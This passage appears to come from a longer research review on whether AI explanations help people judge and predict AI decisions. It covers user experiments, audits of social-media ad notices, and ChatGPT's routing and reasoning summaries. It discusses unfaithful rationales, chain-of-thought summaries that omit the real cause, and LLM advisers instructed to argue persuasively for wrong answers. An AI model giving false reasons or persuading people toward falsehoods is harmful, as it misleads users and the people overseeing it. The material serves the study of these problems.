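A remedy for misplaced trust has to help people tell good advice from bad, not just make them more suspicious. Suppose a loan officer accepts 80% of a system's right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones, and after a warning accepts 60% and 40%. The officer now follows less bad advice but also less good advice, and the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 20 percentage points. People have become better at telling good advice from bad only if that gap widens.

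Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people judge answers better when they read arguments for and against them. They showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants mostly could not solve the problems but knew enough to follow an explanation. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement.

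There were five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw a different kind of explanation, which was either R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, a post-hoc argument for the answer, or post-hoc arguments both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust | Rated helpful |
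|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | – |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 72.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 56.5% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants who saw the one-sided argument accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers and 74.0% of the correct ones, so their false trust was 58.0 / (58.0 + 74.0), or 43.9%. By this measure, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. This result fits poorly with the paper's main claim that chains of thought and one-sided explanations create false trust.

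The measure and the claim differ because false trust depends on how many right answers people accept as well as how many wrong ones. The one-sided argument led people to accept slightly more wrong answers than they did with no explanation (58% against 54%) but many more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of those they accepted. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each mistake does. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may harm a patient, which is more serious than a student accepting a wrong answer to a practice problem.

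People accepted wrong answers least often, 47% of the time, when they saw arguments on both sides, and they still accepted more right answers than they did with no explanation. In Palod and colleagues' results, the summary of the reasoning also improved both figures, by smaller margins, although they describe the two-sided explanation as the only format that did. The full chain of thought widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as much as the two-sided explanation did, mostly because people accepted more right answers.

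The groups were too small for any of these comparisons to be reliable. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54% to 47% amounts to about seven judgements, and chance would often produce a difference of that size. Even the increase in the gap from 6 to 21 points could be due to chance. Two-sided explanations are promising but need a much larger trial.

The most striking result on faithfulness is in the helpfulness ratings, which measured whether participants felt the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to the post-hoc argument for the answer, which a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote after R1 had finished. They gave the lowest ratings to R1's chain of thought, the only text in the experiment that could have played a part in producing the answer. However, a chain of thought can still be unfaithful, and a long,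 messy one is hard to read.

Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. But they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

### Sources and contradictions

Readers can also check an explanation against outside information. After watching people use ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people and a fictional assistant called Theta. Each person answered eight obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's answer was wrong half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

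| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gap was negative at first because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more likely than its right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer, but not reliably more for the right ones. Participants also rated the quality of the justification 5.5 out of 7 for both right and wrong answers.

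Sources raised participants' agreement with Theta's right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When participants opened a source, their final answers were correct more often, especially if Theta was wrong (37% against 24%). Those who clicked may already have been more careful, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

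The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Broken or invented links might make people trust a wrong answer more, particularly if they never open them. Sources also help only with claims about the world. A link to the bank's lending rules could confirm that high debts are grounds for refusal, but not that they were the reason for this refusal.

Participants were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave the country's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Across answers with and without sources, participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was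 no explanation.

The contradictions may have improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or only made them doubtful. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so Kim and colleagues could not check whether one would also turn people against a right answer. The researchers also had not planted the contradictions, and the three questions with contradictions may have differed from the rest in other ways. A developer who edits out contradictions to make explanations read better could remove one of the few warnings that readers notice.

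### Learning from the right answers

People might also learn from experience which systems to believe. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. After each conversation, the students learned the right answer. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the student's own answer.

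Among students whose adviser had always been right, 95% switched to its answer on the fifth question. Among those whose adviser had always been wrong, 61% still switched, even though the researchers had pointed out its four errors. The students had been unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations but did not learn the right answers. The adviser that had always been right persuaded 90% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%. On a 7-point scale of how often the adviser had said incorrect things, the students gave the first adviser 3.0 and the second 4.0. These ratings alone would have suggested that they had begun to recognize the bad adviser, but they followed its advice about as often as the good adviser's.

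The third experiment was a harder test, with 420 students and random assignment to feedback or none. The last question was one that the student had answered correctly with great confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. These are the shares of students it persuaded:

| Adviser's earlier answers | Students who had learned the right answers | Students who had not |
|---|---|---|
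| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between the advisers could be due to chance. With feedback, students learned to discount the adviser that had always been wrong. But they also became more willing to follow the other adviser, which persuaded 67% of them to give up a correct answer. Feedback therefore didn't protect them when a previously reliable adviser made a bad argument.

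Students could learn how far to trust an adviser without reading any arguments. Some received only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. After feedback, 25% followed a wrong hint from an adviser that had always been right, compared with 6% when the adviser had always been wrong. Fewer people followed advice given in a hint than in a conversation, but the adviser's record mattered in both.

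Conversation sometimes helped people separate true claims from false ones. On the first four questions of the third experiment, students without feedback who disagreed with the adviser accepted 81% of its arguments for right answers and 48% of its arguments for wrong ones. With one-line hints, they were no more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. The students had been confident about these questions, and those who were right may have known enough to resist a false argument. When students were unsure, as on the last question of the first two experiments, true arguments were no more persuasive than false ones.

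In the fourth experiment, some participants had a human adviser instead of a language model. All of them received feedback. On the last question, human advisers won 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. For the model, GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. The model's smaller gap suggests that its fluency helped false claims more than true ones, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

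A bank would struggle to give its staff feedback like this. A loan officer may learn years later whether an approved borrower repaid, but will never learn whether a refused applicant would have. Repayment also shows only whether the decision was right. If a system usually makes good decisions but gives false reasons for them, feedback on its decisions could teach the officer to trust the reasons too.

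## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's understanding

A loan officer who has read a hundred of a system's explanations may feel that they know how it decides. Researchers have to test this with a task, such as predicting the system's next decision. Few experiments measure both how well people think they understand a system and how well they do on such a task. In two that did, people felt they understood far more than their predictions showed.

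### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
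2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including zippers and can openers.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question about each mechanism and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

The second ratings were lower, by about half a standard deviation in two of the original studies. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

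Psychologists still disagree about what causes the illusion of explanatory depth. One account is that people mistake a rough idea of what something does for knowledge of how it does it. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that people also lower their ratings of how well they understand something after trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon. Part of the drop may therefore come from a general loss of confidence rather than from discovering a particular gap in their knowledge.

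*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that an explanation from an outside source could make the illusion worse when people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. If a letter gives the 48-month term as the reason for a refusal, the reader may think they know how the bank treats long loans, even though the letter describes only one decision.

### Lenders who thought they understood the AI

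*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure to AI explanations. Participants played private lenders, and a random forest predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, such as credit history and number of dependents. A table of 16 loan requests showed SHAP scores as colours, red for facts that raised the predicted risk and blue for facts that lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the prediction by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%. Participants could load more requests, or invent a borrower and watch the prediction change.

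The researchers supervised 40 people by video call, and another 107 took part online without supervision. Everyone rated their understanding several times on a 7-point scale. A 4 meant they knew which facts mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they also knew the effect of each value and how the facts interacted.

| When participants gave the rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
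| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI decides | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the AI's output for new borrowers | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions they got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The prediction test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the AI's risk estimate would fall in, and two asked which of three borrowers the AI would rate as the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would produce about 1.9 correct answers on average (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so participants had learned something, but they got about two thirds of the questions wrong.

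Taking the test did not lower participants' ratings of their own understanding, so they apparently did not notice that they were failing. The online group's ratings stayed high until participants saw their scores. The supervised group's ratings also fell after participants wrote an explanation, perhaps because they worked harder at it. They spent 10.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.7 online. The final ratings were lower than those given after exploring the explanations for 63% of supervised participants and 72% of online participants. These final ratings may be too low, since a bad score is discouraging. The online group's final rating was even lower than its rating before seeing any explanations, although participants had presumably not forgotten what they knew.

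Some participants made mistakes by generalising from individual borrowers. One decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other facts, then loaded more requests and found a borrower who did not fit this rule. Others concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed the effect of gender. People could draw the wrong rule even when the scores for each borrower were accurate. Similarly, a refusal letter that accurately explains one decision can leave the applicant with a false idea of how the system treats everyone else.

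Chromik and colleagues' experiment shows that people overrated their understanding. It does not show how much of that understanding came from the explanations, because everyone who took the prediction test had seen them. The explanations were coloured numbers, and prose might work better or worse.

### People predicting a chatbot's answers

Hong and Roth made the missing comparison, using written explanations, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). They told 28 student volunteers how a "robot" had answered a yes/no question. The volunteers then predicted its answer to an altered version, even if they thought that answer would be wrong, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Later they repeated the task with the robot's explanation of its first answer. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and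 the robot answered no. The altered question supposed that someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

The robot was GPT-4. The researchers used 50 starting questions and altered each in seven ways, for example by adding a fact, replacing a word or changing "all" to "some". They also gave the task to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. The table shows the participants' overall results, and GPT-4.1's results for one type of altered question and one type of explanation.

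| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People: correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| People: average confidence (1–5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| GPT-4.1: correct predictions | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4.1: questions it attempted | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4.1: correct when it attempted one | 86.0% | 88.1% |

People became much more confident but barely more accurate. The two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance, given that there were about 100 questions of each type. Participants always answered first without the explanations and then with them, so practice may also have contributed to the gains in accuracy and confidence.

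The models' scores rose far more than people's, by an average of about 15 points for GPT-4.1 and 30 for GPT-3.5, but much of this difference comes from the scoring. The models could decline to predict, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as a wrong answer, while people had to guess. In the table, GPT-4.1's score rose by 14.9 points mainly because it attempted more questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose by only 2.1 points, about as much as people's.

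The models' predictions also often differed from people's. GPT-3.5 agreed with the participants on about 60% of the questions and GPT-4.1 on about 57%, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. This is a reason for caution about the earlier simulatability results, most of which came from models predicting other models.

Explanations helped people most when they stated a rule that also covered the altered question. One explanation said that school lunch programmes in the United States serve eligible students, from which a participant could infer how the robot would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. When the altered question changed an assumption behind the original, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing. Some explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction. After reading one that compared mail carriers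 with more dangerous jobs, a participant assumed that the robot would call police work dangerous, but it did not.

### Clearer charts and higher trust

Companies often present AI decisions as charts, which many people find hard to read. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether written explanations help. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol explain seven charts, including a ranking of the factors in a credit-risk model and a heat map of a suspected fault on a circuit board. Each of 128 participants saw every chart once with the text and once without it, in random order. Each time, they rated their own understanding of how the model worked and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5.

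The text raised average perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Only 75 participants passed all the attention checks, but their results were similar. Both ratings also rose in an earlier run with 63 people and explanations by GPT-4o.

Truss and colleagues then estimated how much of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in perceived understanding. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points, and each additional point of perceived understanding came with 0.682 points more trust. The product, 0.239, is 94% of the total increase in trust of 0.255 points.

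This calculation does not prove that feeling informed made people more trusting, because the researchers varied the text but could not vary perceived understanding separately. Someone who simply liked the text might have rated both statements higher.

The experiment did not test actual understanding, since nobody had to predict a decision, find an error or answer a question about a chart. Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have created an illusion of understanding, and they recommend adding comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance. If it did, the increase in trust is worrying, because false text that seemed equally clear might have raised trust just as much.

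Even an honest rating of understanding can be hard to interpret. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone, not learn about radio waves. The text in the chart experiment included instructions for reading each chart, so participants may have reported that they understood the model when they had only learned to read a heat map.

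The text also gave some participants a reason for trust that did not depend on understanding the decision. The explanation of the circuit-board chart ended with a result from an earlier study, in which such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That chart was one of the two with the largest gains in both ratings. A fairer comparison would have given everyone the accuracy figures, whether or not they saw the rest of the text.

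### Measuring what people can do with a rationale

A good test of a rationale in a real product would measure whether users can predict new decisions, detect a false rationale, and get a wrong or unfavourable decision changed. Users' ratings of their own understanding are still worth collecting, because a rationale that gets high ratings but low test scores is misleading people.

Researchers could test refusal letters by having volunteers play the applicant, change one thing in the application and apply again. The share of second applications that succeed would measure how useful the letter was, and it should be higher with the true letter about the 48-month term than with the false one about debts. If the real reason was the applicant's age, researchers could instead count how many volunteers objected to the use of age.

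Palod and colleagues argue that people who can check an answer do not need the explanation, so a test should use people who can follow the explanation but cannot verify the answer. The test also needs a comparison group that sees only the decisions, which Chromik and colleagues' prediction test lacked.

### A possible test for a router

A company with a router like Topaz could randomly assign developers to four groups. Everyone would study the same 12 routing decisions, including the task, the cost setting and the chosen model, but not the formula. The groups would differ in the text that came with each decision:

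| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| Choice only | None |
| Template | A fixed sentence filled in from the decision log |
| Prose | A language model's summary of the same log |
| False prose | An equally fluent summary that gives the wrong reason |

The developers would rate their understanding and then predict the router's choice in 16 new cases, without any text. The main outcome would be each group's percentage of correct predictions compared with the choice-only group's.

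The new cases should change only the cost setting or only the required skills, so that true and false reasons lead to different predictions. The Technical Diagnosis task in the Topaz case study would work well. A developer who knew that Gemini had won on price would expect Claude to win once cost no longer counted, while one who had read that Gemini was the better match would wrongly expect Gemini to keep the task.

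If the false-prose group rated its understanding as highly as the template group but predicted worse, the company would know not to rely on the ratings. If the two groups predicted equally well, the developers might have ignored the text, or the cases might have been too easy.

In the second part, the company would reveal that some of the earlier reasons had been false. Each developer would then read ten new rationales, five of them false, with access to the log. Each developer's score would be the percentage of false rationales they flagged minus the percentage of true ones they flagged, so a developer who flagged everything would score zero.

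The last part would test whether developers can correct a mistake. The company could enter Claude's price as three times the real one, the error that would explain the published Topaz results. It would then tell developers that a task had gone to the wrong model. They would pass if they found and corrected the price. Overriding that one decision would not count, because the router would keep making the same mistake on other tasks.

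The test would need more people than most such experiments recruit. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, a common rule of thumb is

people per group = 16 × (spread of scores ÷ difference)²

If developers' prediction scores had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, detecting a 10-point gain would take about 41 people per group, and detecting a 5-point gain would take about 164. Detecting a 2-point gain, like the one among Hong and Roth's students, would take more than 1,000 per group.

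## Explanations in products people use

A company could run the router test just described only if it knew which of its explanations were false. Outsiders who study a product rarely know this, because the company doesn't release its records of how the product made each decision. A few auditors have arranged to know part of the real reason for a decision in advance, so they could compare it with the reason users saw.

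### Facebook advertisements that the auditors bought

Facebook advertisements have a "Why am I seeing this?" button that opens an explanation. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested these explanations by running their own advertisements. They chose the audience for each one, so they knew which criteria the explanation should have listed.

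The researchers asked 35 people, mostly colleagues and relatives, to install a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw and the notices that came with them. They then ran 135 campaigns with bland advertisements for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, aimed at audiences that included these volunteers. Ninety-six campaigns reached at least one volunteer, and the researchers collected 254 notices from 14 people.

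In 79 campaigns, recipients had to meet two or three criteria at once, but every notice named only one. When the criteria were of the same type, the notice always named the most common one. For an audience interested in both video games and photography, it named video games, an interest that Facebook assigned to 915 million users, compared with 659 million for photography. That reason was true but incomplete, because recipients also had to have the photography interest.

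The notices began with words such as "One reason", so they were not presented as complete. The choice of reason is more troubling, because the most common criterion usually explains the least about why a particular person got the advertisement. Andreou and colleagues point out that an advertiser could hide a sensitive criterion by adding one that almost everybody meets, such as using Facebook on a phone.

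Some notices also included a possible reason that nobody had chosen. In 65 campaigns the researchers set no location, yet every notice said that the advertiser "may" want to reach people in the recipient's location. Andreou and colleagues call these notices misleading rather than incorrect, because "may" expresses only a possibility. They suspect that Facebook's software added the location automatically, and they do not think the company meant to deceive anyone.

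Facebook's software produced these reasons by filling in a template, not by using a language model. A template avoids the garbling seen in Topaz's prose, but somebody still has to decide which facts go into it.

Even a complete list of criteria would have explained only the advertiser's part in choosing which ad a person sees. Facebook also runs an auction among the many advertisers competing for that person's attention. Andreou and colleagues left the auction out of their audit because its result depends on every competing bid and on Facebook's matching algorithm.

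### A TikTok account that never commented

TikTok also tells users why it recommended a video. Auditors cannot choose who sees an ordinary video, so Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, ran automated accounts and recorded everything the accounts did. One account never posted a comment, yet for 34% of the videos that TikTok recommended to it, the explanation included "You commented on similar videos".

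The explanation cited comments that didn't exist, so the researchers could reject it without knowing how TikTok ranks videos. But they could not find out the real reason. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t For You*, note that TikTok starts inferring a new user's tastes from implicit signals, without waiting for the user to choose whom to follow. TikTok might cite comments in place of signals that are harder to put into words.

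The 34% comes from an account built to expose this error, so it is not an error rate for ordinary users. Someone who comments every day would find the same sentence plausible, and it might be true. Mousavi and colleagues also found that every explanation included generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country. Such a reason can be accurate without explaining why TikTok picked this video over thousands of other popular ones.

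### When software chooses the audience

Buying an advertisement reveals less than it did in 2018, because Meta, Facebook's owner, now encourages advertisers to let its software find the audience. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) studied the notices after this change. They collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 people in early 2024 and looked at those for local businesses and services, where they expected the notice to mention the area or something the person had done online. In 67% of these cases, the notice gave only generic facts, such as being over 18 and living in the United States.

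Castleman and Korolova call these notices unfaithful, but that label may be too simple. If a local clinic's only instruction to Meta was to reach adults in the United States, the notice reported that choice correctly but left out why Meta's software then picked people who lived near the clinic. The researchers suspect that automated targeting explains most of the generic notices, but they could not see which campaigns used it.

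The researchers also tested whether people could change what they saw. Participants were interested in either parenting or weight control, and a randomly chosen half of each group told Facebook to show them less on that topic. The table gives the average share of ads related to the topic, counting partly related ads as half.

| Topic and group | Before | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, no change to settings | 13.0% | 19.1% |
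| Parenting, asked for less | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Weight control, no change to settings | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| Weight control, asked for less | 3.8% | 11.4% |

The shares may have risen because the researchers had sent many participants to websites about their topic. They conclude that the setting is ineffective, because neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. Yet both differences suggest a modest effect, which a study with at most 22 advertisements per person could easily have missed.

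In 2023, Meta announced that its notices would include topics summarising how a person's activity "may inform the machine learning models" behind the advertisements (quoted in Search Engine Land). According to Castleman and Korolova, these topics come from models similar to the ones that deliver the advertisements, which would make them post-hoc rationales. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who work at Meta, write that the system is hard to explain because its models connect activity and advertisements in unintuitive ways and the explanation has to be ready in one or two seconds. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2024), Burgess, Carah and colleagues still found that the explanations did not always match how the system worked.

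The redesign had one clear benefit. Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026), in *A Year Under the DSA*, examined 38,011 Facebook notices from 2017 to 2025 and found that the newer ones separate the advertiser's choices from Meta's inferences. But Meta also removed details such as the employer or level of education that an advertiser had targeted, and it became vaguer about where its data came from.

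### Specific notices and accurate ones

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to give users "meaningful information" about the main criteria that determine who sees an advertisement. Benzaamia and colleagues compared how four platforms meet this duty in Germany, using 3,500 notices from each.

| Platform | Explanations with specific details | Explanations that named a source of data |
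|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 99.6% | 72% |
| Facebook | 98.6% | 84% of those the researchers could assess |
| X | 76.8% | About 15% |
| YouTube | About 1% | About 15% |

The researchers used only an explanation's wording to judge whether it was specific. "Aged 18 to 24 and living in Germany" counted as specific, and "based on your age" did not. Specific details are more useful to a reader, but they can still be wrong.

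Benzaamia and colleagues separately tested the accuracy of YouTube's explanations. Four new profiles with different privacy settings, one of them not logged in, ran the same 60 searches, such as "Rent a car". Eleven advertisements appeared for all four profiles. The profile with personalisation and search history switched on saw search terms among the reasons given for these advertisements. The other three saw only the time of day and their general location. The researchers infer that the searches had triggered the advertisements for all four profiles and that YouTube disclosed this to only one. This is likely, but they had not bought the advertisements and could not see their settings. Some advertisers may also have been targeting everyone in the area.

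For another test, the researchers bought a YouTube advertisement. They targeted it at France, set no other criteria and let Google's software optimise the delivery. Google's public record of advertisements then listed demographic information and "contextual signals" among the advertiser's choices. The researchers knew this was wrong, but they could not tell whether Google's software had used these criteria and the record wrongly listed them as the advertiser's, or whether nobody had used them.

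### Automatic switching in ChatGPT

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and replaced the list from which ChatGPT users had picked a model with a router that chose for them. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that OpenAI explained in its launch post that the router switches to deeper reasoning when needed. A technical document also named the models involved, including smaller and faster versions. Users could therefore learn that a router existed and what it was for, but VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT did not reveal which version of GPT-5 handled a request or why.

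Many users found the answers worse than before. According to The Decoder, some suspected that OpenAI was steering costly requests to cheaper models. The day after the launch, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had broken for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Either a fault or deliberate cost-cutting could have sent hard questions to a weak model, so the poor answers were consistent with both explanations. Altman's explanation is plausible, but only OpenAI had the records to confirm it.

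Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering. This would tell users that a switch had happened, but not why. The changes that followed mostly gave users more control. On 13 August he announced a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT users revolt over GPT-5 release* (2025). In March 2026 OpenAI reorganised the menu around speed and depth of reasoning, and The Decoder found the setting for automatic switching under "Configure".

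According to OpenAI's current help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the quick Instant setting on the paid Plus and Pro plans no longer moves to a higher level of reasoning for complex requests, even if the user asks it to "think harder". Users of the free and cheapest plans can select "Think" for harder questions, and they can learn from the page that they will get GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI describes as the cheapest model in its family.

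One kind of automatic switch remains on the Plus and Pro plans, where ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". That reason could be accurate every time without telling users what in their message caused the switch.

Switches that follow a fixed rule are easier to explain. The Decoder reported that after the complaints in 2025, paying users could send 3,000 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model. Users could check that rule by counting their messages, but nobody outside OpenAI could check a router's judgement that a question was easy.

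### Summaries of a model's reasoning

While a reasoning model works on a question, users may also see an account of how it is reaching its answer. Several leading companies show only a summary of the chain of thought, as was the case with GPT, Gemini and the newest Claude models in the LessWrong test of planted hints.

Summarising a chain of thought adds another step where the real reason can be lost. Suppose a hint changes 1,000 answers, the chain of thought mentions it in 700 of them, and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions. Readers would learn of the hint in only 560 cases. These numbers are invented, but a summary can't reduce the loss unless it restores what the chain of thought left out. A summariser could also introduce its own errors, as the language model did when it turned Topaz's log into prose.

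If a summary of a model's chain of thought doesn't mention a hint, an outsider cannot tell whether the model never mentioned it or the summariser dropped it. The developer has both texts and could measure how often each happens. But even a perfectly accurate summary would omit whatever the chain of thought omits.

A reasoning summary also can't be expected to explain the routing, because the router chooses the model before that model starts to reason. A user could read a faithful account of how a cheap model reached its answer and still not know why the router chose that model.

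### What auditors can reach from outside

Audits can catch faults that laboratory tests of a model would miss. Facebook's practice of naming the most common criterion was a product decision that no experiment on a language model would have revealed. Audits also cover the settings, menus and notices that people see. A small audit can prove that a fault exists, since one false notice disproves the claim that all of them are accurate. But a sample of 35 colleagues and relatives cannot be used to estimate how often Facebook's other users were misled.

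Auditors cannot rerun an advertising auction with the same competitors, as laboratory researchers can rerun a loan model after changing one detail of an application. They may not even be able to match an advertisement's notice to its public record. Benzaamia and colleagues could link only 189 of their 3,500 YouTube notices to a single entry in Google's public record. On X, they found advertisements whose notice cited an interest in data centers while the public record listed laptop and desktop computers. One of the two may have been wrong, or X's software may have broadened the audience, but the researchers could not tell which. They wanted to buy advertisements on X to investigate, but the company did not approve their account in time.

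Chatbots are even harder to audit. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman he believed GPT-5's router sometimes split one request between several models, which would explain contradictions within an answer, but he could not confirm it. A research router like Topaz has a decision log he could have checked. The Court of Justice's ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case gave authorities and courts a way to see a disputed method, but researchers using a browser extension have no such access.

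If OpenAI showed which model produced each answer and which rule triggered any switch, auditors could check part of its routing. They could write requests that should trigger each rule and compare the results with the stated reasons. They would still need the router's scores to find out whether cost had also influenced a choice.
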